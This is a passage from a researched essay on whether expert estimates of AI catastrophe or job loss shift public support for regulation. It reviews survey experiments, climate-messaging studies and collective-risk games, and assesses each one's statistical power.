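The average estimate rose 6 points, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. The largest increase, 12 points, was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Those two may have been swayed by counterarguments the moderator put to Nate Soares, such as the possibility that training on human writing makes language models easier to align with human values, but two people are too few to show a trend. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*,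 AI experts who read articles about AI safety became slightly more concerned, though that change was also too small to establish an effect.

Anonymity may have reduced the pressure to agree with Soares. However, the researchers could match both surveys for only about half of the roughly 180 people present, and 40 people answered only the first. If the least persuaded people were also the least likely to answer the second survey, the matched sample overstates the change.

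Attendees were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so a high answer, like Marcus Williams's 70%, can be an argument for regulation.

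## Experiments with forecasts of when AI arrives and whose jobs it takes

In several experiments, researchers showed people forecasts about AI and jobs, then asked them what governments should do. These forecasts are more like p(doom) than most headlines are, because they contain a date, a probability or a clear direction that researchers can vary. Most of the policies they asked about concern income and training rather than safety. But the samples are far larger than those in the two small p(doom) studies, and some of the forecasts were reassuring.

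### A date for human-level AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the experts in the texts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

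Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which describes how distance in time affects judgement. If near events feel more concrete, a 2026 date should worry people more than a 2060 date and make them want more protection. The abstract, published in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecast groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

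The abstract and the university's article give no effect sizes, but the sample size indicates how small an effect the experiment could have detected. With about 610 people per group, it would usually have detected a difference between two groups of at least 0.16 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points on a yes/no question that splits people evenly. For the three forecast groups combined against the control group, these thresholds are about 0.13 standard deviations and 6.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a 3-point change in support for retraining.

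The 2060 forecast is the most relevant to the complacency claim because it puts the danger 36 years away. Readers of that forecast showed no sign of wanting less government help than people who read nothing. But a distant date is weak reassurance, because it implies that the job losses will still come, whereas a 1% probability of catastrophe implies that there will probably be no catastrophe.

### Why 2060 worried people more than 2026

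Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss compared with the control group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. This is odd, because human-level AI arriving in 2060 would not threaten jobs before 2034. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the distant date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Readers may similarly disbelieve an extreme p(doom).

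Disbelief can explain why the 2026 forecast had little effect, but not why the 2060 forecast raised worry about the next decade. If a reader expects AI to take many jobs in 2050 and gives the 2026 forecast a weight of only 0.1, her expected date moves to about 2048. If she instead sees the 2060 forecast and gives it a weight of 0.5, her date moves to 2055, so the forecast she finds more credible should make her less worried. For a reader who starts at 2100, the same weights give about 2093 and 2080. The 2060 forecast then moves her date more, but both dates are still far beyond the next decade.

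The explanation works better if the texts also alarmed readers. Those who found 2026 absurd may have dismissed the whole text, including its list of threatened occupations, while readers of the 2060 text may have taken the list seriously and paid little attention to the date. This fits another result reported by UC Merced, that the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would occur. Worry could therefore rise even if those estimates hardly moved.

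Chance is a simpler explanation. If all three forecasts truly raised worry by 0.11 standard deviations, each would have reached statistical significance only about half the time, and the 2060 forecast would have had a one in three chance of showing the largest rise. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 therefore do not show that the two forecasts had different effects.

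Menon and Zhang did not test how much the forecasts' credibility mattered. They asked participants how confident they were in their own predictions, but a person can be unsure of her own prediction and find the experts' even less believable. Researchers could repeat the experiment and either ask participants to rate the forecast's credibility or attribute the same date to sources that participants trust more or less.

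### Earlier experiments on automation

Zhang had found much the same pattern before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), she raised people's awareness of workplace automation and measured their policy preferences. This did not reduce their opposition to globalisation, as it might have if they had come to blame machines rather than foreign trade for lost jobs. Nor did it increase their support for preparing workers for future disruption. Zhang published the work in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. Her doctoral dissertation also includes an essay on how expert forecasts about automation affect Americans' beliefs and preferences.

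A forecast about workers' own occupations, rather than the whole country, did change policy preferences. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers information about the probability of job loss in their occupations. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that workers preferred, but not their intentions to protect themselves. A p(doom) figure is also personal in a sense, since extinction would include the reader, but it doesn't mean that she is in more danger than anyone else.

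Reassuring forecasts have also had an effect. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to employment. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about the likely effects on the labour market, which reduced their concerns. According to an earlier version of the paper, the message was that automation has zero net effect on employment.

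The effect on demand for policy depended on what people already believed, and some groups moved in opposite directions. People updating their beliefs would produce this result, since pessimists and optimists would both move towards "no net effect". An average effect of zero in Zhang's experiments could likewise mean that opposing reactions cancelled out.

### Optimistic and pessimistic politicians

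The largest experiment in this group measured political action as well as opinion. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement.

The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. None of the statements was an expert forecast. Each also combined a prediction with a political programme, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

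Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, with texts that matched the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene (points) | Willing to sign any petition (points) |
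|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 (p = 0.033) | −3.0 (p = 0.017) |
| Balanced | +4.0 (p = 0.001) | −3.5 (p = 0.005) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 (p < 0.001) | No significant change |

The response to the optimistic statement is some of the best available evidence that reassurance about AI can lower demand for government action. The effect was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5.0 to −0.2 points, and came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs before reading the statement, as expected if people update their beliefs on what they read. A study with a few hundred people per group would almost certainly have missed an effect this small.

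However, demand for "intervention" could fall without support for regulation falling, since politicians could also intervene by subsidising AI. When participants chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, by similar amounts. For the optimistic statement too, this rise was at best on the edge of significance. If it is real, that statement made readers of it slightly less likely to want politicians to intervene at all but slightly more likely to pick stricter rules from a list. Having just thought about AI may have made any policy on it more appealing.

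After the balanced statement, more people wanted intervention, but fewer were willing to sign a petition. People may feel less able to commit to a cause when a politician tells them the future is uncertain. They may also feel less need to petition when he promises to look after both workers and innovation. A newspaper that reports a wide range of expert p(doom) estimates also tells its readers that the future is uncertain. Its article might increase support for regulation in a poll but make readers less likely to act on that support.

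There is some doubt about the petition results because people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the control group had no statement to read. The control group ended up with 3,304 people, and the other groups had 16% to 20% fewer. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, many readers probably quit. Those who stayed were probably more patient, but there is no obvious reason why patient people would be less willing to sign. The extra work may also have tired people, though the pessimistic statement required similar work and had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

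Across the whole sample, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did when they received the link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not trace the signatures back to the statements people had read, so they can't show that optimism reduced actual signing. Even with that information, the study could usually have detected only changes of about 1.3 percentage points or more, which is nearly half of the 3% signing rate.

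About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and the researchers found no remaining differences in policy preferences. This is weak evidence that the effects had vanished. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up would usually have detected a difference of about 7 points, but the original effects of the statements were all smaller than that. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had fallen, so participants had also heard a lot of other political news.

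### A stated chance of job gains

Only one of these experiments on job policy varied the odds of an outcome for society as a whole. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. In their preregistered experiment, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, participants read about an employer considering generative AI. The stated chance that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed ranged from 30% to 100%. Because the odds were hypothetical, participants did not have to decide whether to trust an expert.

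Participants rated their support for adoption on a five-point scale. Support fell as the chance of net job gains fell, and it fell more among women. Women and men gave nearly equal support at a 100% chance, but at 30%, women's average was 2.63 and men's was 2.98.

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues report in a 2025 conference abstract, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, that women's support for government intervention against AI rose as AI's benefits became less certain. Men's support for regulation barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. The published accounts give no figures for these changes.

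The result for women comes closest in this group to a dose-response between a stated probability and support for regulating AI. Better odds made women less supportive of intervention, as the complacency claim predicts. The result for men looks more like probability neglect or a fixed opinion about regulation, but the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Even if all of the roughly 1,500 men had seen either 30% or 100%, it would usually have detected only differences of about 0.14 standard deviations or more. Any levels in between would have left fewer men at each end and weakened the test further.

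The women may have been reacting partly to the loss of certainty. Magistro said in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) that the gap between men and women "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". In a separate question, participants chose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Men and women who preferred the gamble rated the risks of AI about equally, and the gap appeared only among people who preferred the guaranteed money.

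If people react mainly to the loss of a guarantee, a change from 100% to 90% could matter more than a change from 90% to 30%. No serious p(doom) estimate is zero, so lowering it from 10% to 1% would not guarantee safety and might have little effect. If support instead changes in proportion to the odds, the effect would also be small, because 9 points is only about an eighth of the 70-point range in the experiment. Either way, the change in support for regulation between a 1% and a 10% p(doom) would probably be much smaller than the change among women in this experiment.

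### Why safety regulation may respond differently

People who fear that AI will take jobs disagree about the best remedy. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026), 6,056 Americans and Canadians chose up to three policies from a list of ten. The largest group, 37.5% of the sample, expected AI to replace workers' skills and harm consumers. Compared with people who expected AI to complement workers' skills, this group was more likely to choose taxing or regulating AI and reducing immigration, and less likely to choose education and retraining.

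A frightening forecast about jobs could therefore lead some people to support retraining and others to support restrictions, leaving average support for each policy almost unchanged. These are correlations, though, and people's politics may influence both their beliefs about AI and the policies they support. Retraining and a basic income also cost public money, and many people oppose such spending for reasons unrelated to AI. Mandatory safety testing costs taxpayers much less, so support for it may change more when people's sense of the danger changes.

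In at least one experiment, support for restricting the technology seemed to respond more than support for other job policies. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If this holds more widely, we can infer little about support for licensing or a pause from the lack of an effect on support for basic income or retraining in Menon and Zhang's experiment. But their participants also rated limits on automation, which are closer to safety regulation, and support for those did not rise either.

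Workers may also see retraining as their own responsibility, as participants in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups often did. Changing careers offers no protection against extinction, so people who take an AI catastrophe seriously have little alternative to collective action. Their beliefs about that danger could therefore affect their politics more than beliefs about job loss would.

People's existing beliefs are another reason for caution. Most adults know something about work, and many have seen technology change a job, so they may have firm opinions that a short forecast hardly changes. That would fit what Menon and Zhang call "stubborn" beliefs about automation. Few people have firm opinions about extinction, so an expert figure might change their estimates more, though perhaps not for long.

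Even firm evidence about a familiar tool can change beliefs without changing behaviour. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of workers saw expert assessments of how much time ChatGPT saves. The assessments changed their beliefs for at least two weeks but did not change their use of ChatGPT. Workers said that employers' restrictions and a lack of training held them back. Citizens who become more worried about AI may face obstacles too, such as not knowing which bill to support or whom to contact.

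A registered trial may soon show whether a forecast about jobs affects support for regulating AI. Bottan and Preuss planned to survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June 2026. One group would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, another would watch one on how it can make workers more productive and better paid, and a control group would learn about an unrelated economic theorem. They would then measure expectations about jobs, views on redistribution and an "AI-Specific Regulation" index, which combines several answers into one score. Bottan and Preuss do not appear to have published results.

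The trial can test reassurance directly by comparing viewers of its hopeful video with the control group. Half the participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions, to test whether a reminder of AI alone changes the answers. With about 500 people per video, the trial would usually detect a change of 0.18 standard deviations in the regulation index, so it could miss an effect as small as the one Battiston and colleagues found. Both videos are about work and neither states a probability, so even a clear result would be better evidence about economic optimism than about a low p(doom).

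## Survey experiments that vary climate forecasts

Climate researchers have used forecasts of global warming to run the kind of dose-response test that research on p(doom) lacks. For *The limits of alarm* (2026), Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia surveyed 3,019 people in Spain in April 2024 and showed each person one of six forecasts for 2100. Each forecast consisted of a temperature graph and a short text attributed to "some experts".

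| Warming by 2100 | Rise in extreme weather events | Effects on the economy and health |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 15% | Some |
| 2°C | 25% | Present, with no adjective |
| 2.5°C | 50% | Significant |
| 3°C | 100% | Very significant |
| 3.5°C | 150% | Very significant and irreversible |
| 4°C | 200% | Irreversible and catastrophic |

Respondents then rated two of three policies: building renewable energy plants, subsidising electric cars and helping owners make buildings more energy-efficient. They scored from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the state should pay for each policy and how willing they were to pay higher taxes for it.

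Neither answer differed significantly between the scenarios for any of the policies. Willingness to pay higher taxes was slightly higher at 1.5°C and 4°C than in between, the reverse of what a fatalism effect would produce, but chance could easily explain differences that small. Support for state-funded renewable plants may not have risen because it was already high, but a ceiling effect can't explain the tax answers, many of which were around 5.

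### What the Spanish experiment could have missed

About 330 people rated each policy after each scenario, so a comparison between the mildest and worst scenarios would usually have detected a difference as small as 0.22 standard deviations. That is equivalent to 11 percentage points on a yes/no question that splits people evenly, or about 0.65 points on the 0–10 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 3 points. A test for a steady trend across all six scenarios would usually have detected an only slightly smaller difference, about 0.55 points.

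The rise in extreme weather was 13 times as large in the worst scenario as in the mildest, but support stayed about the same, so a strong dose-response relationship is unlikely. However, the experiment would almost certainly not have detected an effect as small as the 2.2-point drop estimated earlier for a low p(doom).

Rodon and colleagues' analysis of European survey data from 2016 suggests how large an effect to expect. In Spain, each one-point increase in worry about climate change on a five-point scale went with about 0.4 points more support for renewable energy subsidies, after converting support to a 0–10 scale. Even if worry causes support, and the worst scenario made everyone one point more worried than the mildest did, the experiment would have failed to detect the resulting difference in support more than half the time. They also report no measure of worry after people read the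 forecasts, so the worst scenario may not have frightened people any more than the mildest.

Left-wing respondents supported the policies more than right-wing ones, but the study found no difference in how the two groups reacted to the scenarios. This is only weak evidence that they react alike, because about 100 left-wing and 55 right-wing people rated each policy after each scenario. With groups that small, the researchers could usually detect a difference between the reactions only if it was at least about 2 points on the 0–10 scale.

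All six groups read a forecast, so the results can't show whether reading one changed support. Rodon and colleagues used the 1.5°C scenario as their baseline because most people had already heard that temperatures would rise. The results are compatible with the alarm explanation, in which a warning affects support but the size of the number in it does not.

Forecasts of the planet's average temperature in 2100 may also be too abstract to change anyone's mind. In May and June 2025, Rodon and colleagues surveyed 3,997 people about more concrete dangers. They kept the warming at 2.5°C and varied whether torrential rain, floods, wildfires, heatwaves or droughts would become more common. The texts mentioned places in Spain that had recently suffered these disasters, such as Valencia for torrential rain and Galicia for wildfires. A control group did not read about any disaster.

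Naming torrential rain, floods or heatwaves as a local disaster had no significant effect on support for state-funded renewable plants or for higher taxes to fund them. Naming wildfires or droughts had some significant effects, but in inconsistent directions. Five disasters and two questions gave ten comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would make two or more of them significant about 9% of the time. Each group had about 670 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, so naming a local disaster probably had no large effect.

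### Changing beliefs without changing policy views

If a forecast doesn't change support for a policy, people may have ignored it, or they may have believed it without changing their politics. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measured several of the steps between hearing a message and supporting a policy. They told a randomly chosen group that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Most people had underestimated this figure, and the average guess was 85%. The table shows the differences between this group and a control group, in standard deviations.

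| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

People greatly changed their idea of what scientists think, slightly changed their own beliefs, and hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. Each group had about 3,500 people, so the test was far more sensitive than the Spanish one. The top of the last interval corresponds to a rise of only 4 points on an evenly split yes/no question. However, the respondents were not representative of their countries, and 68% had a university degree.

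Another group also learned that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. They became no more worried or supportive than the group that saw only the 97% message. They may have learned little from the 88% figure, since participants already guessed 84% on average. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not have been convincing enough, because other research has found that even slight disagreement among experts can weaken a message. Experts disagree much more about p(doom), so their estimates may persuade people less than the 97% figure did.

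Greater worry doesn't necessarily lead to greater support either. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. One group watched a video about the damage climate change would do in their country. A second watched one explaining the costs and benefits of three policies: a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax that returns the money to the public in equal cash payments, and a green infrastructure programme. A third group watched both videos, and a control group watched neither.

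The video about damage made people more worried, but it barely changed their support for the policies. With all the countries combined, the groups were large enough to detect a change of about 2 percentage points. The video about policies raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, by 27% of the control group's level on average. It had a smaller effect on support for the car ban.

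Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the difference to what people's support depends on. Beliefs about whether a policy would cut emissions and pollution accounted for 24% of the variation in support, and the belief that their own household would lose money accounted for another 15%. Worry about the consequences of climate change accounted for about 4%. The video about damage left people's views of the policies themselves largely unchanged, but after the video about policies, the share who thought poorer people would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30% to 47%.

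People's own actions followed the opposite pattern. The video about damage made them more willing to sign a petition and to donate part of a lottery prize they might win to reforestation, while the video about policies did not. If beliefs about AI work the same way, a low p(doom) could make people less likely to sign a petition or give money without much changing their support for licensing.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. None increased donations, but six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. An AI experiment with 500 people per arm would probably miss effects of that size.

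Messages about whether action works can have larger effects. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign on climate change. The outcomes included writing a real letter to a representative. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and the satisfaction of taking part, and raised advocacy by up to 10 points. A frightening probability of AI catastrophe may therefore lead to more action if it comes with evidence that campaigns can succeed.

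### Good news about emissions

Most of these experiments used alarming messages, while the complacency claim is about reassuring ones. The best-known evidence for complacency about the climate comes from *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016). In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distressed and were less motivated to help reduce it than those who read the pessimistic one.

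The complacency claim predicts this sequence. But the main result compares optimism with pessimism, so the pessimistic message could have caused some or all of the gap by raising motivation. The groups were also small. If they were equal in size, a difference had to reach about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect was 0.1 standard deviations, any significant estimate was therefore at least twice too large.

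Hornsey and Fielding's results may also reflect demand effects, because they asked people how the message had affected their motivation, which makes the study's purpose easy to guess. Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *Good news about good news*, tried to avoid this problem in a preregistered experiment with 2,001 Americans. They gave participants a ten-question quiz about climate change, then told randomly chosen people the correct answers to up to three questions, as if merely marking the quiz. The answers were that solar and wind power employ four times as many Americans as coal, American carbon emissions had fallen by about 15% since 2007, and the cost of building large solar plants had fallen by about 80% in ten years. Most people had given gloomier answers, and 96% had underestimated the number of solar and wind jobs.

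The good news had no significant effect on worry, willingness to pay higher taxes, support for stronger climate policy or donations from a possible $100 prize. The estimates were fairly precise. The 90% confidence interval for the effect of all three facts on support for stronger policy runs from about −0.09 to +0.09 standard deviations, or roughly 4.5 points either way on an evenly split yes/no question. This result would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin but not one with a 3-point margin.

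The one hint of complacency is that each extra fact reduced donations more among the third of respondents with the most pessimistic quiz answers than among the least pessimistic third. This difference did not pass the stricter significance threshold that the researchers set to account for their many tests, but it is still worth checking for in an AI experiment, among people with a high prior p(doom).

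The facts did not make people noticeably more confident that the world would halve its carbon emissions by 2050, so Chiancone and colleagues consider it an open question how people would respond if they did come to see the problem as more solvable. They also point out that good news could increase or reduce contributions. It may give someone who thought failure was certain a practical reason to contribute, but someone who already contributes may stop if she decides that success is certain without her.

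Results from other studies are also mixed. In *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, university students saw climate change as less of a risk after reading about green technologies, even when the text did not mention climate change. The title of *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* states the opposite result for behaviour. Chiancone and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, in which Americans watched either a hopeful video or a "doom and gloom" one. The choice of video had no effect on their perception of climate risk or on how likely they were to change their behaviour or become activists.

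### Correcting climate pessimism

Some people are far more pessimistic about the climate than scientists are, just as some have a much higher p(doom) than most AI experts. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that about 60% of people in high-income countries think climate change is likely to cause human extinction if nothing is done to limit it. Yet only 37% of the control group in those countries supported the carbon tax with cash payments, so expecting extinction doesn't guarantee support for a particular remedy.

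The 60% figure helped prompt a study by Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*. They wondered whether people who see collapse as inevitable support extreme policies or give up on policy altogether. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in November and December 2025. They first asked what respondents thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projects for 2100. In the middle-of-the-road scenario they used, climate damage grows, but the world also has more people and a higher average income than today. They use the term "doomers" for respondents who expect worse climate damage and also a large fall in income per person, population or both.

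The researchers used two versions of the information to separate the effects of alarm and reassurance. One described only the projected climate damage, and the other added the projected growth in income and population. They planned for 2,000 people to read the first version and 3,000 the second, with control groups of the same sizes.

Bilén and colleagues preregistered the prediction that both versions would raise support for moderate measures, such as labelling products or a modest carbon tax. For more extreme measures, such as a large carbon tax or a ban on fossil fuels, they expected the version describing only the damage to have no effect and the fuller version to lower support. If they are right, a survey that asks only about moderate measures would not detect the complacency effect. The AI equivalent would be a low p(doom) that reduces support for an indefinite pause but not for mandatory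 testing.

The researchers have so far presented only preliminary descriptions of about 6,000 respondents' beliefs, not the effects of the information. The experiment should usually detect a change of 3.6 percentage points from the fuller information, or 4.4 points from information about the damage alone. To be detected, a difference between the two effects would need to be about 5.7 points. The researchers also planned a follow-up survey, which may show whether any effect lasts, and a choice between keeping a cash bonus and using it to cut carbon emissions, which may show whether any effect extends to behaviour.

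Even a clear fall in support for extreme measures could reflect a view about fairness rather than complacency. Someone who learns that future generations will be richer may think it fairer for those generations to pay more of the cost, while remaining just as worried about the climate. This fairness argument doesn't apply to a low p(doom), which might therefore have a smaller effect on support for extreme measures.

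### What carries over to AI

There are good reasons to doubt that the effects found in the 27-country test would be the same size for AI. If they were, a figure that changed people's perception of expert opinion by 0.47 standard deviations would change support for regulation by only 0.02 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. An experiment would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect that change.

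The most important difference between climate and AI forecasts is familiarity. Most adults have heard climate warnings for years, so they learn little from one more forecast. Većkalov and colleagues found that telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change shifted estimates of the consensus most among those who had not heard the figure before. AI catastrophe is a newer subject, so a stated probability of it could change beliefs more than a climate forecast does, though this difference may shrink as the subject becomes familiar.

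Many people take their view of climate policy from their party, which could make it harder to change. AI regulation seems less divisive for now. The AI Policy Institute's poll found 86% support for an AI off switch, so most members of either American party are unlikely to be opposed. However, partisanship does not explain the climate results very well. Rodon and colleagues describe climate change as relatively unpoliticised in Spain, yet support did not change there either. Voelkel and colleagues found that messages had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. The 97% message changed right-leaning people's estimates slightly more than left-leaning people's, probably because right-leaning people started further from the truth.

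The policies also differ in cost. Rodon and colleagues asked people to pay higher taxes, and the carbon tax and car ban would directly affect household budgets. Support for mandatory AI testing, which would cost most voters little, may be easier to change. But the lesson about effectiveness probably applies to AI too, because a reader convinced that AI is dangerous still needs a reason to think licensing would make it safer. This may be why Johanna's hopeful article worked.

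The Spanish scenarios also varied how bad the outcome would be, while a p(doom) figure varies how likely it is. Halving the damage and halving its probability reduce the expected loss equally, but people may not respond to them the same way. If people show probability neglect, they should react more to severity than to likelihood, so the flat Spanish result would suggest that p(doom) has even less effect. But p(doom) could have more effect, because nearly everyone knows that 50% is a much bigger chance than 1%, while many people may have no sense of how much worse 4°C of warming is than 1.5°C.

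Even the mildest Spanish forecast included more extreme weather. If most people want action whenever they expect some harm, support would be the same across all six scenarios for that reason alone. To test whether a 1% p(doom) might reassure people, an experiment needs to keep the disaster the same and vary its probability, as researchers have done in climate games played for real money.

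## Experiments that measure behaviour when the odds are changed

The best known of these games comes from the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They gave 180 students €40 each and divided them into groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could pay up to €4 a round into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it held less, the players lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Ten groups played at each probability, and the players knew theirs from the start.

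| Chance of losing savings if the group misses the target | Player's payoff if everyone pays a fair share (€20) | Player's average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

If the odds made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five successes and none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A gap as large as the one between five and one would arise about 14% of the time, so it is weaker evidence that the odds matter.

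The payoffs offer a simpler explanation for this pattern than complacency. When the chance of loss is 10%, someone who pays nothing in a group that misses the target has a 90% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €36 on average. Someone who pays a fair share in a group that reaches the target keeps €20, so a selfish player does better on average by paying nothing. The group's six members can also expect more in total if nobody pays (€216) than if everybody pays a fair share (€120), so even a public-spirited player who understood the odds would let the group miss the target.

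At 90%, paying makes sense only if a player expects the others to pay too, because nobody can reach €120 alone. Mistrust could explain why half of the groups playing at those odds failed.

Paying is worthwhile in this game when the chance of loss (p) times the €40 at risk (L) is greater than the €20 share (c), so p has to exceed 50%. The same calculation can justify an AI law at a much lower probability. If a law would remove a 1% risk of death, it is worth having for anyone who values their life at more than 100 times what the law costs them. If it would remove only a fifth of that risk, they would have to value their life at more than 500 times the cost, which most people probably still would.

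A fairer test of complacency would make paying worthwhile at every probability. If each player's fair share were €2 and the group's target were €12, players who cooperated would keep €38, while players in a group that paid nothing could expect €36 at a 10% risk. If groups still stopped paying at 10%, the payoffs could no longer justify their choice.

### When nobody knows how much effort is enough

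In Milinski's game, players knew how much money would prevent the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, made that amount uncertain. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. A computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from a range that the players knew.

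| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The average threshold was always 150, but cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down at about that width. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying the chip therefore pays only if R is at most 15 / 0.95, or 15.8.

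For the group, however, the chip is worth buying even when the range is 100 chips wide. It costs €1 and brings the ten players €1.50 in reduced risk and €0.50 in returns. A selfish player would refuse to buy it but should vote for a rule that made everyone buy one. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly argue that when climate thresholds are very uncertain, countries need enforcement such as the trade restrictions that protect the ozone layer. A fall in voluntary contributions is therefore poor evidence of a fall in support for regulation, and could even be a reason to regulate.

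Later results are less clear. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, half of the players' total, groups contributed about as much when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 as when it was fixed at 100. When the average was 150, groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 contributed significantly less than groups with a fixed threshold.

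Some groups began with the 50–150 range and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. They then contributed more than groups that received no warning. This is one of the few results in which a more demanding forecast clearly increased costly action, perhaps because players also learned from it roughly how much they still had to contribute.

Nobody knows how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree on the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier threshold games gave players known probabilities, which real dangers rarely have. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty about the threshold also reduces cooperation when players don't know the odds, but that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

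### Experts' estimates of how infectious COVID-19 was

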